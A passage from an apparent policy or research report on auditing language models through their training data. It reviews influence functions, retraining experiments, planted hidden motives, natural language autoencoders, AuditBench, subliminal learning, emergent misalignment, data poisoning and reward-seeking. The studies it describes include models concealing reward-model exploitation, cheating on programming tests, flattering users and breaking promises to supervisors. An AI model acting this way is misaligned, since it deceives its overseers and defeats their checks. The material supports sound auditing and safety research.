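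*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reviews further problems that arise with large networks. The formula assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss. Developers usually stop earlier, and the loss of a real network is often flat or curves downward in some directions, so H may have no usable inverse. With the standard fixes, the formula estimates something other than the effect of removing a document. Training is also partly random, so even the true effect varies from one run to the next.

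The Hessian is also far too big to compute. It has an entry for every pair of weights, so for a model with 7 billion weights it has 49 billion billion entries. Researchers therefore approximate it. One method, K-FAC, approximates it layer by layer using much smaller tables. The crudest method ignores curvature and just compares gradients.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested three such approximations against retraining. They took a property of English, such as the use of "himself" and "herself," and removed every sentence they could find that had it. They trained one small model on the full corpus and another on what was left. If only the first model learned the property, it must have learned it partly from the removed sentences, and a good approximation should rank those sentences as influential.

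Results varied widely by property. For sentences like "there are few cars," up to 86% of the ten top-ranked examples came from the removed set. For "himself" and "herself," at most 30% did, although an ordinary keyword search found the right sentences every time. For facts about the world, the best methods reached 35% with one corpus and 26% with another.

For a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, most of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two names. This may be less of a mistake than it seems, because models evidently pick up many facts from scattered and indirect evidence. The model trained on Wikipedia had learned roughly 660 of the facts it had a fair chance to learn. The team then removed the sentences that mentioned both names, along with many that mentioned only one, and a retrained model failed on just 261 of those facts. If models learn this way, no short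 list of documents can explain what they know.

The models were small, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite an earlier study of models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

Repetition seems to be a large part of the difficulty. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. When a fact appeared in one document, a method called TRAK ranked that document first about 90% of the time. When 50 differently worded documents stated the fact, fewer than 10% of them made TRAK's top 50. A method related to K-FAC dropped less, from 70% to 45%. Keyword search did well throughout, partly because the invented facts contained unusual names.

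Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the loss. If a model predicts a word with probability p, then

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the log-odds loss

where the log-odds loss is an alternative that depends on p / (1 − p). Once the model predicts a word with 99% confidence, the usual gradient is only 1% the size of the alternative. The words that state a well-learned fact therefore almost vanish from the calculation, and the rest of the document drowns them out. Switching to the log-odds loss and counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents from 1% to 100% in one test. Across several methods and datasets, the gains were 35 to 72 percentage points.

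These improvements are large for facts that can be stated in a few words. A habit like flattery may be harder to put into a few words, and the benchmark did not test for one. Even for simpler behaviors, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent studies in which influence scores poorly predicted what happened when researchers removed documents or changed their weight in training. An auditor could still use the scores to choose which documents to test in an experiment.

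### Retraining on altered data

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, ran such experiments on two OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They started from an early checkpoint, changed some of the training documents that came next, and repeated that stretch of training, which took 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one. They kept all the other documents and their order the same, so any difference from a run on the original data had to come from the changes or from chance.

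Two runs on identical data gave different models, because spreading the work over many GPUs introduces small random differences. The researchers had picked exam questions that the 7-billion-weight model first answered correctly at the end of the stretch. When they retrained it on the same data, it got only 78% to 85% of these questions right, so they repeated every run three to five times.

The first experiment concerned facts about pairs of names, such as Paris and France. The researchers replaced the 0.5% to 4.7% of documents in the stretch that mentioned both names. The models learned fewer of the facts, but still scored 31 to 67 percentage points higher than they would have by always guessing the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either name stopped the learning completely, but this meant changing 17% to 44% of the data. Accuracy on other facts barely changed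 in either case, so the replaced documents had mattered for these facts in particular.

For the exam questions, which often don't involve a pair of names, the researchers replaced the 1,000 documents that best matched each question. They tried a keyword search and a search by similar meaning. The table gives the accuracy of the 7-billion-weight model:

| Test | Original data | Keyword matches replaced | Similar-meaning matches replaced | Always guessing the most common answer |
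|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% | 26.9% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% | 27.6% |
| SciQ (science) | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% | 25.0% |

Keyword search found the more important documents, but even without them the model did much better than guessing.

The experiment on gender bias is the most relevant to an audit. The researchers gave the models sentences that mention two professions and a pronoun, and asked which person the pronoun meant. The models did better when the pronoun fitted the stereotype, for example "he" for a job that mostly men do. For the professions that showed this bias, the researchers replaced the stereotypical pronouns with the opposite ones in the documents mentioning those professions. After retraining, both models showed less bias, for mostly male and mostly female jobs alike.

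The studies of LAION could show only that bias in a model correlated with bias in its data. In this experiment, changing the data changed the bias, which is much stronger evidence of a cause. But the experiment covered a short stretch near the start of training, so it doesn't show how much of a finished model's bias comes from pronouns, or whether the rest of training would have brought the bias back.

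Retraining for longer quickly becomes expensive. Sindlinger and colleagues estimate that repeating all their experiments on small models would take about 730 GPU-hours, which a university can afford. For larger models, a common rule of thumb gives a rough idea of the cost:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

Training the largest OLMo 2 model takes about 6 × 32 billion weights × 4.6 trillion tokens, or about 9 × 10²³ operations. A GPU that managed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 600,000 hours. At $2 an hour, testing one altered corpus would cost about $1.2 million, before any repeats. A model with ten times the weights and five times the data would cost 50 times as much, or about $60 million. Publishing a frontier model's corpus would not make such experiments affordable for most outsiders. They would have to retrain short stretches, which requires the developer's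 checkpoints as well as its data, or use smaller models and hope that the results carry over.

Small models do allow experiments on whole corpora. For *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on four public web corpora. The largest model had 3.36 billion weights and by the same rule would take about 840 GPU-hours to train. On all ten tests, models scored higher when the word frequencies in their corpus were closer to those in the test. The researchers then filtered one corpus, keeping only documents that brought its word frequencies closer to those in the tests they were targeting, and scores on those tests rose. The study is about ability, not disposition, but it suggests that a statistical feature of a whole corpus can affect what a model does even when no single document stands out.

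### Counting what comes next

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token, so the most direct link between model and data may be a simple count. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, compared the predictions of Pythia models with this ratio:

p(next token | phrase) = times the phrase comes before that token / times the phrase occurs

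If a phrase occurs 1,000 times in the corpus and "Paris" follows it 900 times, the probability of "Paris" based on these counts is 0.9. A model that fitted its training data perfectly would make the same predictions. Izzo measured the gap between the model's predictions and those based on the counts, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common).

For 20% of the phrases tested, the gap was below 0.006, so the count almost completely explained the model's prediction. That share would be different for ordinary text because Izzo deliberately included many common phrases. The closest matches were mostly computer code and templates that appear in the corpus thousands or millions of times.

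Many of the largest gaps involved phrases that occur only once or twice. The count then gives a probability of 100% to whatever came next, while the model reasonably assigns some probability to other continuations. More surprisingly, the models also did badly on some very common phrases with many possible continuations, even though the training data contained plenty of examples.

The method works only for phrases in the corpus, and it covers one token at a time. An auditor's question will usually be new to the model, and the answer may be hundreds of tokens long. Counting can therefore explain how a model completes a standard software license much better than what the model says about a politician.

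*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) also studied Pythia and similar models, and found that three simple measures account for up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that models give to words: how common the word is, how often it follows the words just before it, and how similar its meaning is to the rest of the sentence. But most of that variation is the difference between likely and unlikely words in ordinary sentences. A model could become noticeably more flattering through small changes in a few word choices, with the 98% figure hardly changing.

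Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, asked which kinds of text matter at which point in pretraining. They avoided choosing a behavior to measure and used the distance to the finished model instead:

contribution = ‖θ\* − θₜ‖² − ‖θ\* − θₜ₊₁‖²

The first term is the squared distance from the weights at step t to the final weights θ\*, and the second is the same distance one step later. A passage has a positive contribution if training on it moves the model closer to its final weights. In 18 versions of Pythia, literature was relatively important early in training, while science and technology became more important later. In the version studied most closely, 8–10% of passages near the end of training moved the model away from its final weights.

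The result for early training is less certain. Nishida and colleagues had to use the saved checkpoints to estimate contributions. When they checked the estimates against exact values in a small model, the correlation was 0.95 late in training but only 0.62 early on. Distance between weights also doesn't measure behavior. When they instead measured how much each passage helped the model predict particular kinds of text, the shift from literature to science did not consistently appear.

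### Who uses the open models, and what they have found

Liu and colleagues give no figure for how many people use OLMoTrace. The five studies of OLMo and Pythia give some idea of who works with these resources and why:

| Study | What it used | Where the researchers work | Disposition studied | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farid and colleagues | OLMo 2, OLMoTrace | University | Moral judgments that vary by language | Testing |
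| Nadkarni and colleagues | OLMo 2, its data and checkpoints | Universities, Allen Institute for AI | Gender bias | Testing |
| Izzo | Pythia and its corpus | Company laboratory | None | – |
| Michaelov and colleagues | Pythia and its corpus | Universities | None | – |
| Nishida and colleagues | Pythia, its data and checkpoints | Universities, research institute | None | – |

All the users were researchers, and three of the five studies were about how models learn in general. People who request clinical trial data also mostly want to answer new questions rather than check old results.

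None of the five studies reports a safety-relevant disposition that testing had missed. They are a small part of the research on these models, and none was designed to find such a disposition, so there could be examples elsewhere. But these methods are unlikely to uncover one, because somebody has to notice the behavior before using them. OLMoTrace requires an answer to search for, and an influence function requires a behavior φ to measure.

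Other work on tracing safety problems also begins with a known behavior. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) proposes tracing harmful, stereotyped or false answers through the model's internal activity, which is easier to handle than all its weights. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes how 200 training examples affected the rules a small Llama model uses to refuse requests. Meta does not publish the model's pretraining corpus, so the examples came from a later stage of training.

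An auditor looking for an unknown disposition would have to start with the corpus, notice something odd and then test whether the model had learned it. Reading the corpus would not be enough if the cause left no visible trace in the text. Researchers can directly measure how much the data helps by planting a hidden behavior in a model and seeing whether auditors find it.

For now, explaining a known behavior is a more realistic use of open data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) calls explanation the distinctive use of these methods, but it focuses on developers, who could use the explanations to choose better training data. An outside auditor could use the same explanations to argue with a developer about the remedy. For example, if an audit finds that a hiring model favors men, an experiment like the pronoun-swapping one could show whether editing the corpus would reduce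 the bias or whether the developer has to look for the cause in post-training.

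## An audit experiment with and without the training data

Anthropic has planted the same hidden motive in a model several times and counted how often auditors found it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) compared auditors who could search all, part or none of the training data.

### The planted motive

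The target was a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. In reinforcement learning, another model, called a reward model, often grades the answers. The model being trained can earn high scores by exploiting the reward model's flaws instead of giving good answers. Anthropic deliberately trained the target to do this and to hide it.

In the first stage, Anthropic added invented documents to the pretraining corpus. The documents described a fictional University of Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. The biases ranged from harmless ones, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, to dangerous ones, such as a bias against answers that tell people to see a doctor. In the second stage, Anthropic used example answers and reinforcement learning to train the model to act on 47 of the 52 biases while concealing the reason.

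The other five biases appeared only in the planted documents. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a public copy of the target from Llama 3.3 70B and likewise kept five biases out of the post-training examples. Their model acted on those five too, which someone who read only the post-training examples would have had little reason to expect.

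Anthropic first gave the original target to four teams of people, and three of them found the motive. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the team that failed could only query the model, while a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded. Because that team had both, its success does not show how much the data helped.

In 2025 Anthropic repeated the test with AI agents in place of people. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that a single agent found the motive 13% of the time, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The paper describes both a search engine for the training data and interpretability tools, which examine the model's internal activity, as key to success.

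Even the interpretability tools depended on the training data. The main one, a sparse autoencoder, learns from text how to break a model's internal activity into features that often match recognizable concepts. The 2025 agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the target model's training data, including the planted documents, and failed with one trained on a corpus without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worried that the autoencoder was just a complicated way to search the corpus.

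### Putting internal activity into words

As a language model reads or writes, it represents each token as long lists of numbers called activations. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) tries to describe one of these lists in ordinary English. It consists of two models that start as copies of the one under investigation. The first turns an activation into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, measured as

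share of variance explained = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, h̄ is the average activation and E means the average over many examples. Always guessing the average activation scores 0, and perfect rebuilding scores 1. Anthropic's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula does not require the text to be true or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained both models on text summaries that another Claude model had written.

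For the audit, the researchers trained the NLA only on general text, not the planted documents. But the NLA started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained some of what the target had learned from those documents. An auditor could use the NLA without seeing the training data but would need the target's weights.

### What the agents found

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no knowledge of the earlier tests. The agent could talk to the target and, depending on the run, could also search training data, use a sparse autoencoder or use the NLA. It had to find as many of the target's odd behaviors as possible, along with their root cause.

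To win, the agent's report had to establish that the target had learned about its biases as a known flaw of reward models, for example by naming the Oxford study. Noticing that the target put chocolate in every recipe was not enough. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric the researchers had tuned on 22 reports they had graded by hand.

| Data the agent could search | Without the NLA | With the NLA |
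|---|---|---|
| None | Under 3% success | 12–15% success |
| Pretraining corpus only | Better than with all the data | No improvement |
| All training data | Worse than with the pretraining corpus only | Improved |

The percentages come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Without training data, the NLA made success at least four times as likely, while sparse autoencoders made no reliable difference. In a typical success, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the answer and found descriptions such as "known reward model biases." The NLA mainly helped agents connect a behavior they had already seen to its cause. It did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviors they found.

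An agent with the NLA but no training data still failed at least 85% of the time. If runs were independent, a set of ten would include at least one success about three quarters of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰ = 0.75). But in a real audit nobody would know which of the ten reports was right.

An NLA reads one layer of the model, and the researchers also used earlier research to pick a layer with activity related to reward model biases. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to read and might have to train several NLAs.

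Agents did better with the pretraining corpus alone than with all the data, which is the most surprising result for a disclosure law. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the agents strongly expected bad behavior to come from post-training, so they mostly searched the post-training data when they had it. Agents with only the pretraining corpus often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

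The agents' expectation was reasonable, since rewards in post-training caused ChatGPT's goblin habit and probably much of its flattery. The result supports searching each training stage separately rather than disclosing less. It also suggests that an auditor can miss the decisive documents even when they are available.

### Why Claude answered in Russian

The same paper describes a case from a real audit, where nobody had deliberately introduced the problem. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Before the model's release, Anthropic's staff ran an NLA on some of these conversations to find out why.

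In one conversation, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model answered in it. The user's mention of vodka might have explained this, but the references to Russian began before that word. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne," the model still answered in Russian. They then examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the new language long before the switch and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

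This pattern suggested that someone might have translated foreign-language questions in the post-training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for faint signs of a user's "real" language and answer in it. The researchers searched the training data and found pairs like this.

The audit began with a behavior that people had noticed. The NLA suggested a cause, and the training data provided independent evidence for it. Retraining the model without the faulty pairs would be a more direct test, but the behavior and the error are both so unusual that the match between them is already strong evidence.

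An auditor might have found the error without an NLA. A simple program could flag every example whose question and answer are in different languages, and someone could set aside the translation requests and read the rest. The auditor might even have predicted the behavior this way before training. But the auditor would have needed the post-training examples themselves, which neither California's law nor the EU's requires developers to publish, and would have had to think to check for that error.

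### How far the planted test carries over

The planted test made searching the data unusually easy. The documents named the flaw, listed the biases and described them as a known phenomenon, so a two-word search was enough. OpenAI's models, by contrast, mentioned goblins without anyone having written a document explaining why they should. Anthropic calls the test a "toy model" and warns that a real problem might come from extremely rare data, or from no specific data at all. Influence functions would also struggle if no specific data were responsible.

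Anthropic also built the target, the NLA, the auditing agent and the grading rules. The researchers changed the 2025 rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which the old grader had undervalued, so the new success rates can't be compared directly with the earlier 13%. Outsiders can run their own version of the experiment on the public copy of the target, because its makers released the training data along with the model. Simple methods that only query the model failed on this copy.

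Cost is a smaller obstacle than access. The main stage of training an NLA for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, took 16 GPUs a day and a half, or 576 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $1,150, roughly a thousandth of the estimated cost of retraining the largest OLMo 2 model on an altered corpus. But NLAs are slow to run, and running one on every token becomes impractical for conversations longer than about 10,000 tokens. For closed models, outsiders would also need access to the internals, which Goyal and colleagues say companies resist giving because of trade secrets and privacy.

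An NLA's descriptions can also be false. They sometimes quote sentences that never appeared in the conversation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading them for recurring themes instead of details. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) objects that accurate rebuilding does not prove a description true. In an artificial setting with known answers, the two halves of such a tool developed private codes that used false statements to pass along information. Anthropic's researchers had found little sign of such codes, because translating the descriptions into French or rewording them barely affected the rebuilding. But a false statement used as a code could survive translation.

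Bazzani and Mossing (2026, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*) added a short final phase of training in which another model checked the claims made by natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which reduced the number of false claims. They report that NLAs are now common in audits before release, but that longer training made NLAs worse at some auditing tasks even as their reconstruction score kept improving.

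*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents could predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behavior. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that only read the conversation, so an NLA's account of why a model did something is best treated as a hypothesis. Training data is one place to check it, as in the language-switching case.

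### Many planted behaviors

A test built around a single motive may favor tools that suit that motive. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 models made from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as deferring to users who are wrong or quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the hidden behavior.

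None of the 13 sets included a search of the training data, so AuditBench cannot show what that would have added. It does show how much an auditor can learn without it:

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the target continue raw text, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's side, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
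| Choosing the first words of the target's answer, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't require access to the model's internals, although a developer's public service may not allow all of them. Some worked partly by drawing out traces of the training data. For example, one set of models praised the work of Anthropic researchers but treated everyone else normally, and the agent rarely noticed this bias in ordinary conversation. When the agent had such a model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model. Anyone with the training conversations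 could probably have found the same clue by reading them.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. They trained half the models on 40,000 documents describing it and the other half on conversations demonstrating it. They also trained every model not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained with documents and the weaker method, but 22.2% on models trained with conversations and the stronger one. On that harder group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. The target in the NLA test had learned its motive partly from documents, so it may have been easier to audit than a model that learned only from example conversations.

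Tools for reading internal activity helped on the easiest group of models, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools made the agent slightly worse. Extra evidence sometimes distracted it, much as post-training data distracted the agents in the NLA test. With Petri's reports, the agent found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it found an exaggerated concern for animals in only 37, down from 60. In other cases, it did not follow up a useful clue. For models that cheated on programming tasks by writing in the expected test results, a sparse autoencoder pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code.

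Sheshadri and colleagues warn that even their hardest models may be too easy to audit. Each model received brief extra training on one behavior, which tends to change a small, recognizable part of a model's internal activity. A tendency that developed gradually from many parts of ordinary training could be harder to detect in both the model and its data.

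## Behavior that reading the training data does not reveal

The faulty examples that made Claude answer in Russian were easy to recognize once someone opened the right file, but other causes of a model's behavior are harder to see. Some training data carries a trait that no reader can detect, and some seems to have only a minor flaw but changes the whole model. The texts that matter may also be too few for anyone to come across, and rewards and instructions can shape a model without appearing in the corpus.

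### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a preference to another through data that seems unrelated to that preference, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They filtered out answers containing anything except numbers and separators. They then trained a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without telling it about the animal, and asked it questions such as what its favorite animal was.

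In one version of the experiment, training on the numbers raised the share of answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4% when the teacher's favorite animal was the wolf. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, used 30,000 number lists for each animal, and some of their student models named the teacher's favorite almost every time. An auditor with the complete dataset would have seen only numbers. According to Hadley and Gultepe, the original team's checks, which included having other language models examine the data, did not identify the trait.

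The teacher and the student generally must have had the same weights before the teacher acquired its preference. Hadley and Gultepe attribute this to accidental connections inside the network. Telling a model that it loves owls slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student with the same connections can learn to love owls by learning to write those numbers, but a different model lacks those connections.

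They tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the noisy copy as both teacher and student. If the numbers reflected a real association, such as cats having nine lives, the noise should have weakened the effect. Instead, the effect became 1.9 times as strong in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Meta's Llama. Earlier studies also found that shuffling the numbers in each list destroys the signal, which again suggests that the lists have no meaning a reader could find.

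An auditor can judge the risk of this kind of transfer by checking whether the two models started from the same weights. Olmo 3 learned from answers by Qwen models, which started from different weights, so transfer is less likely. The risk is higher when a developer trains each new model on the output of an earlier version. The EU template would require the developer to name the earlier model, but not to disclose what instructions that model had when it wrote the data. Transfer may also sometimes occur without shared starting weights, since *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a report of transfer between different models.

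It is unclear how often subliminal learning happens in ordinary training. Nief and colleagues found it only when they used LoRA, a method that freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1. Hadley and Gultepe found a very strong one in that model, but they also used LoRA. If developers update all the weights in their main training runs, the risk from those runs may be small.

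Outsiders can sometimes recover the hidden trait if they have the model as well as the data. Hadley and Gultepe calculated how training on the lists of numbers would change the original model's weights. The result correlated with the teacher's preference when that preference came from directly altering the teacher's activations. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify the trait from the changes in the student's weights without using the training data, so for this problem access to the model is more useful than access to the data.

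### Narrow flaws with broad effects

An obvious flaw in a file can also have consequences that nobody would expect. Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in general, which they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes the original dataset as 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that had a security hole. After training on it, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

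The OpenAI team got the same result by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than absurdly wrong advice. The rate of bad answers depends on the model and the test, and was 27.7% in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

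An auditor could find the security holes by scanning the code. But when Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same code presented as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. A scanner that counted security holes would have scored both datasets the same. The difference in behavior came from what the examples implied about the character of whoever was answering.

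Later research supports that explanation. The OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training on bad advice. Out of 2.1 million features, the team found ten that strongly controlled the misalignment. One of them, which the team called a "toxic persona," was active in every misaligned model it examined. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned models better behaved. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a similar experiment. Blocking a set of persona-related directions in the model's activations during training cut the rate of bad answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding those directions to a model without the bad training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

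So the bad examples seem to bring out a character that the model had already learned in pretraining. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents from an open corpus for its source. The documents most closely linked to the harmful features included stories about villains and domination. Further training on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on questions and answers derived from the same content did.

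This is discouraging for anyone hoping to predict misalignment by reading a pretraining corpus. Any large collection of web text will contain stories about villains, and finding them doesn't show whether a model will act like a villain. Examining the model itself may be more informative. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions, measured before the narrow training, could help predict how well it would score afterward.

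Auditors who know about emergent misalignment can at least search the post-training data for groups of examples in which the assistant gives harmful answers without explanation, even if the subject seems minor. Finding such a group early could make a large difference, because the damage is easy to undo. The OpenAI team fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code by training the model further on 200 harmless examples.

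### A few documents among a billion

Readable, clearly suspicious text helps an auditor only if the auditor finds it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights to test how many planted documents it takes to change a model. At every size, 250 documents were enough to make the model write gibberish whenever it saw a particular phrase, but 100 were not.

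The number of planted documents needed stayed about the same across model sizes, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. For the largest, the planted documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make large models harder to influence. Ordinary testing could easily have missed the problem too, because the models behaved normally unless they saw the trigger phrase.

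The behavior planted in this experiment was harmless, and the results don't show whether 250 documents would be enough for a frontier model. The largest training corpus had 260 billion tokens, less than a twentieth of Olmo 3's. In related tests, further training on clean text gradually weakened the planted behavior.

Suppose, though, that a corpus of a billion documents contains 250 that matter, and an auditor reads a million at random. The chance of finding at least one is

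1 − (1 − 250 / 1,000,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.25) ≈ 0.22

or about 22%. At a minute per document, reading them would take one person about eight years of full-time work. A 95% chance would require about 12 million documents. These figures also assume that the auditor would recognize a planted document, which could look like ordinary spam.

Targeted search is far more effective. Suppose a program scans the whole corpus for some unusual feature and flags 10,000 documents, including 200 of the 250. An auditor who reads 100 of the flagged documents at random has an 87% chance of finding at least one of the 200 (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If the auditor knows an exact phrase, an index like OLMoTrace's can find every copy in seconds.

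But a targeted search only works if the auditor knows roughly what to look for. David Thiel found the abuse images in LAION-5B largely because child protection organizations had fingerprints of known images. An auditor with no specific suspicion has nothing comparable to search for. A law that gave outsiders only a random sample of the corpus would be close to useless for this problem, even if the sample seemed large.

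### Rewards and instructions

Some behavior comes from developer decisions that do not appear in the training data. In its account of the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI explains that a model's behavior depends on which reward signals are used and how much weight each one gets. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback and memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone.

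An invented example shows how weights can matter. Suppose a main grader gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9:

| Weight on main grader / user ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 60% / 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training favors frankness under the first set of weights and flattery under the second, even though the prompts, the answers and both graders are the same. An auditor who had all of these but not the weights could not tell which behavior the developer had encouraged.

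A reward can also encourage a trait that the grader never considers. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to explain how a trait spreads through a population. For a trait that anyone can judge from the answer alone, the equation is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, T is the average of s over the model's answers, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies an answer's probability. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to become more likely. If half of a model's answers agree with the user, and a training step makes each of them 10% more likely and every other answer 10% less likely, the covariance is 0.05, so the share of agreeing answers rises from 50% to 55%.

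The researchers trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user. The grader rewarded correct answers and ignored the hint. But if the hints in training are right 90% of the time, following them earns the reward just as often, so training can reinforce following hints along with answering correctly. The researchers varied how often the hints were right and measured how much a wrong hint could shift the model's answers. The equation closely matched the changes.

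The grader's rules in this experiment did not mention flattery. The clue was how often the hints were right, which an outsider could notice only by comparing the prompts with the rewards, so both would have to be public.

Reinforcement learning can also change why a model behaves well. A model might do what its developer wants because it has learned the same goal, or because it expects a grader to reward that behavior. The two motives produce the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second motive reward-seeking and measures it in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

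They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then needed that tool to finish the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
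|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A developer that tested the model only when it expected a reward for honesty would have found the late version more honest than the early one. These versions had not been through safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that the public used. Some models also recognize such tests, and may choose the user's side because they think the evaluator wants them to.

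It is not yet clear what makes reward-seeking spread. *Physics of RL*, which analyzes a simple mathematical model, suggests that more varied reinforcement learning makes it more likely, because guessing what a grader wants works on many kinds of tasks, unlike a habit suited to one. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. If variety does matter, the cause would lie in the mix of tasks, so an auditor could inspect every task and grader separately and find nothing wrong.

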